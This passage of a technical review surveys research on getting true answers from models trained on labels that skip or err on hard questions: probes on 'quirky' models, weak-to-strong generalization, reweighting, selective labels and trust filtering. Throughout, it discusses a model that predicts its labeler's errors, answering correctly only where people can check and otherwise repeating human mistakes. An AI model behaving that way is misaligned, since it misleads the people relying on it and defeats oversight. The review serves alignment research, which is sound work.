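The first row is the floor and the last is the ceiling, so the best probe recovered (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or about three quarters of the difference between them. This probe used two sets of activations for each question, one with "true" added as the answer and one with "false". When it was trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested on all of Bob's, it recovered 89%.

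The results behind these averages vary widely. The same method recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on a set of science questions. On two datasets, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no difference to recover.

Whether a probe tracked the truth also depended on which layer of the network it read. Probes on the middle layers mostly did, but probes on later layers, trained on the same questions and labels, sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The training labels fit both, so the choice of layer decided which one a probe tracked. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on new questions of the kind it had trained on. A developer could follow this rule without any correct labels for Bob's questions.

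Another experiment tested whether a detector could flag untruthful answers without correcting them. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on the three datasets where the models answered Alice and Bob similarly, which suggests it detected more than the name in the prompt.

Of the experiments on easy-to-hard generalization, this one comes closest to testing truth against a labeler's errors. It has correct labels on easy questions, predictable errors on hard ones, and an answer key for both the truth and the errors. But several features make it easier than the real problem:

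- **The model learned the truth about hard questions.** Fine-tuning included correct answers to Alice's hard questions, and only the probe was restricted to easy ones. A labeler who skips hard questions provides no such answers.
- **The prompt names the source.** The model can connect the errors with Bob and keep them apart from Alice's correct answers. Labels in an ordinary training set don't come with a name that shows whether to trust them.
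- **Bob makes mistakes on easy questions too.** A real labeler may be right on every easy question and wrong only on hard ones, so the model would see no contrast between a reliable and an unreliable source.
- **The errors follow simple rules.** People's mistakes on hard questions are usually less regular.

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge the most serious gap in their experiments. A model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives correct answers wherever people can check them, as the labeler-predicting model in the theoretical argument does. The quirky models don't test this possibility, because their answers to Alice depend on the truth.

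The experiment also measures what a probe can read from the models rather than what they output, and they kept giving Bob's wrong answers. The result is still encouraging because it shows that training a model to repeat systematic errors doesn't necessarily erase its representation of the correct answer.

### Harder tests for the same methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests lacked complications that developers should expect in practice, and they built datasets with three such complications. For their easy-to-hard method, they trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material. They compared this method with ones that use no labels.

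The first complication is a feature that stands out more than truth does. Each question presented two solutions to a math problem, and the method had to pick the correct one. In one version, the prompt also included a statement that a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

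The professor's remark matters most here because a probe meant to find truth could track the professor's opinion instead. Such a probe would have the same fault as a model that predicts its labeler. However, the professor's opinion was stated in the prompt, whereas a model that predicts its labeler would have to infer the labeler's opinion.

A test with politicians' statements gave a similar result. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the predictions of most methods, including the easy-to-hard probe, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this.

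The second complication is an unbalanced training set. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a malicious program. In practice nearly all the available examples would be harmless, so the researchers made 99% or 100% of the training examples harmless. No method that used this training set scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was unaffected because it was trained only on the statements about numbers. It scored 0.87 with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters but 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

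A score of 0.87 is impressive for generalizing from comparing numbers to a task as different as recognizing malicious commands. The difference between the two models fits a result from Mallen and colleagues, whose probes also recovered more of the truth in more capable models. But each result is a single comparison or trend among fairly small models, and a developer would need to know in advance whether a given model is capable enough for the method to work.

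The third complication is that some questions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun laws. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math questions. This share would be 50% if the scores for math and opinions had the same distribution, and would approach 100% if all the opinions got the same middling score. Every easy-to-hard and label-free method stayed below 60%.

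A shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), gives two explanations. Some of the label-free methods learned to distinguish math from politics. Others treated opinions as ordinary facts, and one of these classified all the liberal answers as correct. A labeler would probably have skipped questions of opinion, and those skips would have been informative. If a probe is trained only on clear cases, its training set has no examples for which "neither" is the right response.

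Canavan and colleagues also tried combining the easy-to-hard probe with label-free training, and averaging many probes. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The tests leave out some approaches, such as fine-tuning on easy examples, and their mixture of math and politics is artificial.

### Hard test questions are ones that somebody could answer

Every experiment in this section needed an answer key for its hard questions, so the test sets could include only questions that someone could label. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

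Testing only on questions that experts can label can make generalization look better than it is. Suppose experts build a hard test from levels 4 and 5 of the 1,000-question pool. They can label 160 of the 200 questions at level 4 but only 20 of the 200 at level 5, so the test contains 180 questions. If easy training recovers 90% of the gap at level 4 and none at level 5, and the gap is equally large at both levels, the test will show 80% recovery. Across all 400 questions, the true figure is 45%. Adding more questions selected the same way would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 45%.

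The unanswered questions from Stack Exchange would be a natural way to test models on problems beyond human labelers, but nobody can calculate a supervision gap without knowing which answers are right. Some subjects, such as formal mathematics, partly avoid this problem, because researchers can use a computer to check a model's proof even when no person could have proved the theorem.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a general form of this problem. UK AISI distinguishes the *true task*, which developers want a model to do, from a *training proxy*, a related task that they can grade. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become excellent at the proxy, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, its training and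 score would be weak evidence that it can do the true task. Developers can't measure how well skill transfers to a task they can't grade.

UK AISI sees two possible solutions. The first is to understand generalization well enough to predict it without measuring it. This seems some way off, since results on easy-to-hard training conflict even for exam questions with known answers. The second is to find better ways to judge the true task, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can check. If that worked, developers could test a proxy or train on the true task directly.

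For experiments in the meantime, UK AISI suggests having non-experts label tasks that only experts can grade. It also suggests using research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ends. This would reduce a weakness in the work of both Hase and Kordi, since neither group could rule out that their models had seen the test questions during pretraining. Both kinds of task would let researchers check a model on questions too hard for its labeler, but they still leave out questions that no expert has been able to answer.

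## Reweighting the examples already labeled

A developer with few labels for hard questions can give those labels more weight. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each labeled example 1/s(x) times, where s(x) is the selection rate. If the labeler answered one in five questions of some kind, each of those answers represents five questions. Survey researchers do the same when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* describes the weights as rebalancing the complete cases so that they represent the whole sample.

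### Two conditions

Let D be 1 if an example in the pool has a label and 0 if it doesn't, and let ℓ(x, y) be a model's loss on that example. Averaged over the pool, the weighted loss has the right expected value:

E[D · ℓ(x, y) / s(x)] = E[s(x) · ℓ(x, y) / s(x)] = E[ℓ(x, y)].

The first step replaces D with its average, s(x). This is valid only if examples with the same recorded features x are equally likely to have a label whatever the right answer is, a condition known as "missing at random". Also, s(x) must be above zero for every kind of example in the pool, because a group with no labels has no labeled examples to reweight.

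De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the second condition rarely holds when people's decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so courts have no record of how they behave when released. A model can only extrapolate to them from other defendants. Reweighting also can't correct for the radiologist who sends back every child's scan, because there are no labeled children's scans to weight.

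### Four answers with a fifth of the weight

The labeler in the 1,000-question example answers at least a few questions at every level, so each level has a finite weight.

| Level | Labels | Weight of each | Total weight | Error rate | Wrong labels after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 190 | 1.05 | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 180 | 1.11 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.67 | 200 | 3% | 6 |
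| 4 | 30 | 6.67 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| 5 (hardest) | 4 | 50 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| All | 524 | | 1,000 | 2.2% before weighting, 12.9% after | 129 |

The weighted difficulty mix now matches the pool, with 20% at each level. But the developer has no more information about hard questions than before. A common measure of the cost is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 12,099 ≈ 83.

If losses vary about equally at every level, a weighted average over the 524 labels is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 83. The four level-5 answers cause most of the drop from 524 to 83. The other 520 labels alone would have an effective sample size of about 305, but they would represent only the first four levels.

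The error rate rises from 2.2% to 12.9% although no label has changed. The labeler did no better than chance on the four hardest examples, which now carry a fifth of the total weight. The result also depends heavily on luck, since the weighted error rate is about 2.9% if all four labels happen to be right and about 22.9% if all four are wrong.

A developer could limit the damage by capping the weights. With a cap of 10, the error rate is 5.8% and the effective sample size is about 282. But level 5 then has less than 5% of the weight, so most of the original gap returns.

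Even 12.9% is too low, because this labeler would get 18.8% of the whole pool wrong. The first condition fails because the labels are missing not at random. At level 3, the submitted answers are weighted to represent the skipped ones, but only 3% of the submitted answers are wrong, while about 20% of the skipped ones would have been. Recording how confident the labeler felt about each question, including the skipped ones, might reduce this bias.

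Weighting also can't break the tie between a truth-reporting model and a labeler-predicting one when every label is correct, because the difference between them is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 50. When some labels are wrong, weighting can increase the truth-reporting model's penalty. If the labeler's errors at levels 1 to 4 are fully predictable, the penalty under the earlier assumptions rises from about 62 bits without weights to about 192 bits with them. Part of the increase comes from weights that add up to 1,000 instead of 524, but the penalty is still about 101 bits when they are scaled down to 524.

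### When the learner sets the probabilities

An analyst usually has to estimate the selection rate, but in active learning the learner can set it. The importance-weighted method of Beygelzimer and colleagues is based on this idea. As each example arrives, the learner sets a probability p, requests the label with that probability, and gives any label it receives a weight of 1/p. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the exact selection bias is therefore known, so the learner can calculate the perfect correction.

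The learner still has to choose p well. Beygelzimer and colleagues keep a set of candidate models that have done nearly as well as the best one so far. They set p to the largest difference in loss there could be between any two candidates on the new example, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the candidates all agree, the learner will probably not ask for the label.

They prove that if p never falls below some minimum, p_min, the learner eventually finds the best model in its class. In the worst case, it needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 200 times as many when the minimum is 10%. In their experiments, the learner needed far fewer labels than this bound allows. When telling handwritten 3s from 5s, it asked for less than a third of the labels and did about as well as a learner that saw all of them. On five other datasets, a simpler version used between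 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than with all of them.

These weights correct only for the learner's choice of questions, not for any the labeler skips. In the earlier active-learning example, the learner queried 10, 20, 50, 80 and 100% of the questions at levels 1 to 5 and got 19, 36, 60, 24 and 4 answers. Dividing each count by its query rate gives 190, 180, 120, 30 and 4, the same counts that the cautious labeler produced without active learning, so the reweighted difficulty mix still reflects the labeler's limits.

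### Why removing the bias may not help a neural network

The usual way to do active learning is to choose from a fixed pool, without asking about the same example twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived correct weights for this case. If the pool has N examples and the learner will label M of them, the example it picks at step m gets the weight

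1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1 / ((N − m + 1)·q) − 1],

where q is the probability of picking that example at that step. If the learner picks at random, every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100 labels, an example that was twice as likely as average to be picked first gets a weight of about 0.55.

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the weights remove the bias from estimates of a fixed model's loss. Training with the weights improved linear regressions but made small Bayesian neural networks slightly worse at recognizing handwritten digits. In variations on the neural network experiment, results with the weights were similar to those without them or slightly worse.

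They explain this with a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the training loss too high. The two biases partly cancel, so removing one leaves the full effect of the other. A linear regression hardly overfits, so much less cancels in its case.

This explanation may not hold for a labeler who skips hard questions. The training set is then too easy, which also makes the training loss too low, so the two biases add up instead of canceling. Correcting the selection could therefore help more than it did in these experiments. However, reweighting may not help a flexible network. If the network fits every training label perfectly, its loss on each is zero, and changing the weights leaves the total at zero. Farquhar and colleagues note that Byrd and Lipton questioned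 in 2019 the value of importance weighting for deep learning.

Weighting is easier to justify when a developer is only evaluating a finished model, because the model can't overfit to the weighted examples. But it still requires some labeled examples of every kind. Farquhar and colleagues show that when certain examples are never selected for labeling, the estimate is too low by exactly the amount they contribute to the total loss. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of questions at levels 1 to 4 and 60% at level 5, and level 5 makes up a fifth of the questions. The true error rate is 13.6%, but if the test has no level-5 labels, the weighted estimate is 1.6%.

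They suggest that a learner choose some examples at random so that every example has some chance of being chosen. A developer can't fix a labeler's refusals this way, because the labeler may still leave a randomly chosen question blank.

### Modeling the reason for the gap

Weighting fails if unrecorded factors affect both whether a label exists and what it is. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) proposed a correction for this case and applied it to women's employment. Economists observe a wage only for women who work, and women who could earn little may be less likely to take a job. The average observed wage would then exceed the average that all women could earn.

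Heckman's method uses two equations, one for whether a woman works and one for her wage. Each has an error term for unrecorded influences, and the simple version assumes that the two terms follow a joint normal distribution. Among women who work, the expected wage is then

E[wage | x, works] = xβ + c·λ, with λ = φ(a) / Φ(a).

Here xβ is the wage predicted from recorded characteristics, Φ(a) is the probability that the woman works, and φ is the normal bell curve. The coefficient c measures how the unrecorded influences on working and on wages vary together. The economist first estimates each woman's probability of working from data on all women, computes λ from it, and adds λ to the wage regression as a variable. When selection is nearly certain, λ is close to zero. At the selection rates in the 1,000-question example, λ would rise from 0.11 at level 1 to 2.42 at level 5.

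To estimate c reliably, the economist needs a variable that affects selection but not the wage. Having young children might change whether a woman works without changing the wage employers offer her. If time away from work also lowers her wage, the variable doesn't qualify. Without such a variable, λ depends on the same characteristics as the wage, and only the curved shape of its formula distinguishes its effect from theirs. The correction then depends almost entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution.

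The length of a labeler's queue might affect which examples get skipped without affecting the outcome being studied. A radiologist with 80 chest scans waiting may skip more of them, but the queue doesn't change the patients' conditions. A hurried radiologist may also make more mistakes, however. Queue length could therefore help an analyst study the patients' true conditions, if those eventually become known, but not the accuracy of the radiologist's labels.

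### Bail decisions and selective labels

Judges' bail decisions create a similar gap. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this situation its name. Lenders and employers face it too, since they can't observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid or how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

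A judge may also react to something in the courtroom that isn't in any record, which violates the first condition for weighting. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

Differences between judges can help, because one judge might have released a defendant whom another detained. Those differences can be large. The economist Emily Leslie cites a 1932 New Jersey study in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to them and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

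Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges in a method called *contraction*. Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each get 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 80 do. A developer takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 100 that a model rates as riskiest. If 60 of the remaining 800 missed court, the model would have improved on the strict judge at the same release rate. The developer knows all 800 outcomes because the lenient judge released all 800 defendants. This tests the model in combination with the lenient judge, who had already detained 100 people.

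It is harder to estimate how all defendants would behave. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned judge as an *instrumental variable*, which affects selection but has no other connection to the outcome. For two judges, their formula divides the difference in the share of defendants who are released and return by the difference in release rates:

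(78% − 72%) / (90% − 80%) = 60%.

The 60% figure can't be the return rate for all defendants, because 78% of the lenient judge's defendants are already known to have returned. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, 60% is the return rate among the extra defendants the lenient judge releases, who are riskier than most. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the rate for everyone only under an extra assumption, roughly that unrecorded factors don't link a defendant's risk to how much the choice of judge affects their chance of release. They call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

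Without the extra assumption, the share of defendants who would return could be anywhere from 78% to 88%. It would be 88% if everyone the lenient judge detained would have returned.

Records from two decision-makers can narrow such a range more than the lenient one's records alone. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a recent result of this kind using loans. Suppose an AI system would approve a group of applicants, whom the lender assigns at random to careful or permissive loan officers. Per 100 applicants, the careful officers approve 60, of whom 57 repay and 3 default. The permissive officers approve 65, of whom 50 repay and 15 default. The permissive officers' records alone leave 35 outcomes unknown. Because assignment is random, the 57 repayments from one group can be combined with the 15 defaults from the other. This leaves only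 28 unknown, so between 57% and 85% of these applicants would repay.

A developer could compare cautious and bold labelers in the same way, but labelers supply the answers as well as choosing which questions to answer, whereas judges don't decide whether a released defendant returns. A bold labeler who answers more level-5 questions may only add more guesses. To show more than what the labelers would say, these methods need a later source of truth, such as patients' medical records.

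### Assigning questions at random

A labeler's shortage of hard labels is easier to interpret if the developer assigns questions at random and logs them, because the shortage then can't be due to customers sending that labeler only easy questions.

But the gap remains if labelers may skip questions. Suppose the developer splits the 1,000 questions at random between two labelers with the cautious labeler's habits. Each gets about 100 questions per level and answers 95, 90, 60, 15 and 2 of them, from the easiest level to the hardest, so together they produce the original difficulty mix.

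Sending every skipped question to the other labeler helps a little. If the two labelers' decisions to skip are independent, the selection rate at level 5 rises from 2% to 4%, and level 5 still makes up only about 1.3% of the training set. If both skip for the same reasons, the second attempt adds even less. Random assignment removes the gap only if labelers aren't allowed to skip. The training set then has the same difficulty mix as the pool, but with this competence curve, 18.8% of its labels are wrong.

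## Letting the labeler guess on hard examples

The simplest way to close the gap in hard examples is to forbid the labeler from skipping questions. In the 1,000-question example, it then has to answer the 476 questions it would have skipped, and it gets more than a third of them wrong.

| Level | Extra labels | Expected errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 10 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
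| 2 | 20 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 3 | 80 | 16.4 | 20.5% |
| 4 | 170 | 57 | 33.5% |
| 5 (hardest) | 196 | 98 | 50% |
| All | 476 | about 177 | 37% |

The guesses raise the number of errors in the training set from about 11 to about 188. At 6.6 bits per error, the labeler-predicting model's advantage grows from 75 bits to about 1,250 if every error is predictable. The 299 extra correct labels don't offset this increase. They may make the model better at hard questions, but the developer has to weigh that possible gain against a stronger incentive for the model to copy the labeler.

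Forced answers also hide the labeler's known limits. An outsider who compares the training set with the pool finds no missing examples, and the labels don't show which answers were guesses. A developer who forbids skipping can keep a record of the guesses by asking the labeler to mark each one.

### Guesses that average out

Random guesses do much less harm than predictable errors. Suppose several questions test the same rule, and a model learns whichever answer most of their labels support. Independent errors then tend to cancel out, but errors from misunderstanding the rule don't. With 25 questions, the majority is right 98% of the time if each label has a 70% chance of being right, but only 15% of the time if that chance is 40%. At level 5, where the labeler flips a coin, more labels neither help nor hurt.

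Forcing a labeler to guess on hard examples is fairly safe if the guesses are random. But people who don't know an answer may fall back on the same wrong intuition, which creates a pattern in their guesses that a model can learn.

### A weak model labels for a strong one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a labeler answers everything, errors included, and the model in training is more capable than the labeler. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

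1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They scored the student by the *performance gap recovered*:

(Student − Labeler) / (Ceiling − Labeler),

where "Ceiling" is the score of the copy from step 3. If the labeler scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. The supervision gap of Hase and colleagues starts from a model with no training examples, but this one starts from the labeler's own score. Any result above zero means that the student has outdone its labeler.

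The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak labelers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest labeler and largest student |
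| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelers, over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the answers, without the preferences: about 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence term is added to the loss and rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. It made small students slightly worse. It can help only if the student already leans toward the right answer, and if the student leaned toward what people would say, the term would presumably strengthen that tendency.

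### How much the students copied

A student that was always right would agree with its labeler as often as the labeler was right. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed noticeably more than this, so they had copied some of the labeler's errors. When the labeler was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the peak would have recovered 15 points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. The confidence term reduced agreement, mostly on questions where the labeler was wrong.

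Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit.

Another experiment tested whether the kind of error matters when the labels' accuracy stays the same. The labeler and student were both simple classifiers that read a language model's activations for science questions. The labeler saw only some of the activations and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the labeler exactly. When trained on the labeler's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the labeler. When the researchers replaced the labeler's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the labeler's own, the student got back to roughly the labeler's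 original accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

This is why Burns and colleagues think their main results may be too optimistic. Their students had no prior training in imitating small models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human text. Future models could therefore copy human errors much more easily than the students copied the small models' errors.

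They also worry that the students had seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. To test this, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, label photographs for two newer networks that had learned from unlabeled images. The students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

Fine-tuning a model on labels that include errors can even make the truth easier to find inside it. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate on the original models, 78% on models fine-tuned on the weak labels, and 82% on models fine-tuned on correct answers. Like the "quirky" models that answered for Alice and Bob, the models fine-tuned on weak labels contained more accurate information than their training labels did.

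### When neighboring examples correct a wrong label

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions, a student corrects its labeler's errors and does well on examples the labeler skipped. The proof gives each example a set of neighbors, such as paraphrases of a movie review. Suppose the student usually gives neighbors the same answer, and many wrongly labeled reviews have correctly labeled neighbors. The student then can't copy a wrong label without getting some neighbors wrong, which would increase its training loss.

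The strength of this structure is a number c. Roughly, if we take any large enough group of correctly labeled examples that the student gets right, its neighbors must make up at least c times as large a share of the wrongly labeled examples. Let α be the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half, and let D be how often the student disagrees with the labels. If the student always treats neighbors alike and fits the labels reasonably well, its true error rate is at most

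D + α(1 − 3c/2).

With α = 20%, D = 18% and c = 0.8, the limit on the student's error rate is 14%, so the student is more accurate than its labels. Without neighborhood structure, the same figures would guarantee only that the error rate is below 38%.

To test the theory, Lang and colleagues labeled movie reviews with a crude rule. A review was positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and unlabeled if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained network's representation of each review. The table gives its worst result from five training runs.

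| True sentiment | Rule's error rate | c | Student's error rate on labeled reviews | Student's error rate on skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the labels for negative reviews but not for positive ones, as expected from the measured values of c. It also did far better than chance on the skipped reviews. But the rule skipped them because they lacked two particular words, so they were probably similar to the labeled ones in other ways. A labeler who skips hard questions may leave whole kinds of questions with no similar labeled examples. A blind spot is also a problem, because the scans most similar to one skin fold show other skin folds, all of which the radiologist has mislabeled.

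The result also depends on the student. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". Like a model that predicts the labeler, it would fit every label but learn nothing about the other reviews. Its answer changes when a paraphrase drops one of the two words, so it doesn't treat neighbors alike, and the theorem guarantees little about it. The proof doesn't show that training will avoid such a model.

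### Keeping only the guesses that look right

A developer can let the labeler guess and then discard the guesses that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this with a weak model's labels in *Trust Functions*. They train a small network that uses the weak model's internal activations at the end of its answer to estimate the chance that the label is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers, which for two of the three subjects come from a different test than the questions it later scores. The researchers then train a student model on the highest-scoring labels.

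The next table shows how much of the improvement from correct labels the students recovered. Here the starting point is the student's performance before training, and each student had the same number of labels.

| Subject | Weak labels chosen at random | Weak labels with the highest trust scores |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 12–91% | 93–114% |
| Competition math | 73–85% | 89–93% |
| Chess puzzles | 70–96% | 76–110% |

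The math students were Qwen models, which sometimes improve even when their rewards are meaningless, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the math test with a Llama student. Trusted labels recovered 92% of the improvement, while randomly chosen labels left the student worse than before training.

Trust filtering again produces a selected training set, and the paper reports its difficulty mix. These are the math labels from the smallest Qwen labeler, with selection and error rates calculated from the published counts.

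| Difficulty | Problems in pool | Labels kept | Selection rate | Share of training set | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 335 | 239 | 71% | 57% | 20% |
| 2 | 343 | 106 | 31% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 224 | 20 | 9% | 5% | 35% |
| 4 | 957 | 37 | 4% | 9% | 81% |
| 5 (hardest) | 890 | 14 | 1.6% | 3% | 79% |
| All | 2,749 | 416 | 15% | 100% | 31% |

The filter was about 45 times as likely to keep a label at the easiest level as at the hardest, close to the ratio of 47 for the invented labeler who skips. By filtering, the developer brings back most of the gap that forcing the labeler to answer everything had removed. The filter is also least reliable where labels are scarcest, since about 41 of the 51 labels it kept at the two hardest levels were wrong.

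The chess filter also favored easy puzzles. To test whether this explained its success, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same difficulty mix but without filtering for correct labels. This raised the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion parameters from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% from trusted labels. It lowered the accuracy of a student with 14 billion parameters from 38.1% to 35.9%, while trusted labels raised it to 44.1%. An easy mix may help small students, but it can't explain why large ones gain from the filter.

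The largest student also did better when trained on trusted labels than on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles, which gave 39.9% accuracy. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the official answers, though a chess engine rated many of these as equally good or better. Replacing the differing moves with the official ones lowered accuracy only to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the filter's choice of puzzles.

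Trust functions have limits that matter for human labelers. A person has no activations to read, so a developer would need some other signal, such as stated confidence. The trust network also has to learn from answers assumed to be correct, and if those share the labeler's misconception, it will learn to trust labels that reflect it. The network also doesn't transfer well to a different kind of task. One trained on chess was barely better than chance at judging multiple-choice answers.

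In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) try to avoid a training set made up only of safe labels. They use several automatic labelers to train a model that checks steps of reasoning about biology. They sort the steps into four groups by whether the labelers agree about a step and whether they agree about similar steps. They choose training examples so that each group supplies close to a quarter of the steps. This limits how much the training set favors easy examples, which consist mostly of steps on which all the labelers agree.

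### Which errors a student inherits

Two labelers with the same error rate can be worth very different amounts to a student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students, such as a simple model that reads a frozen network's activations, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. Such a student can represent only certain patterns. In the simplest case, it inherits the part of the labeler's error that lies within those patterns and filters out the rest:

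student's error = its error with perfect labels + the inherited part.

In one of their examples, the labelers have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This can happen if the student would have an error of 2 with perfect labels and the labeler's error has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the larger part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it filters out the smaller one.

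This fits the experiment with science questions, where the student could represent all of the labeler's mistakes and inherited nearly all of them. It also makes the warning about future models more precise. A model that represents human misconceptions well is less likely to filter them out. But the theorem doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a large network, so this is only an analogy.

A developer can't find out which case applies by collecting more unlabeled data. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are compatible with the same inputs, the same answers from two labelers and the same trained students. Under one truth, the first labeler has an error of 3.25 and its student has a worse error of 4.25. Under the other, the same labeler has an error of 11.25 and its student improves on it with 8.25. Without any correct labels, every method for deciding whether training helps is wrong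 at least half the time under one of the two truths.

A small number of correct labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each labeler. With five labelers, unlimited unlabeled data and answers between −1 and 1, correct labels for 100 randomly chosen examples keep the expected extra error from a poor choice of weights to at most 0.04. The number of labels needed depends on the number of labelers, not on the size of the student's representation. But random checks can miss rare kinds of example, such as the radiologist's skin folds.

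All the experiments in the paper are simulations. In one of them, the rank correlation between a labeler's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. The size of this difference for real labelers is unknown.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer who can buy correct labels has to decide how many to buy. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared ways of dividing a budget between correct labels at $1 each and a weak model's labels at $0.10 each. The prices are invented, and only their ratio matters. The student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones.

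| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Weak labels are the better purchase when the budget is too small to buy enough correct labels to train on, but they add nothing when the budget is large. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each kind.

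Mallen and Belrose also tried several refinements. Putting two labeled examples in each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points, and whether their labels were correct made little difference. Buying correct labels for the questions the student was least certain about, as in active learning, raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but hardly mattered at other budgets. The confidence term from Burns and colleagues didn't help, which is consistent with their results for smaller students.

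More capable students needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, 256 correct labels brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while even 1,024 didn't do so reliably for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. This is weak evidence, since the models differed in more than size. But if the trend holds for today's much stronger models, a developer who only wants to bring out existing knowledge has little reason to collect hundreds of forced guesses.

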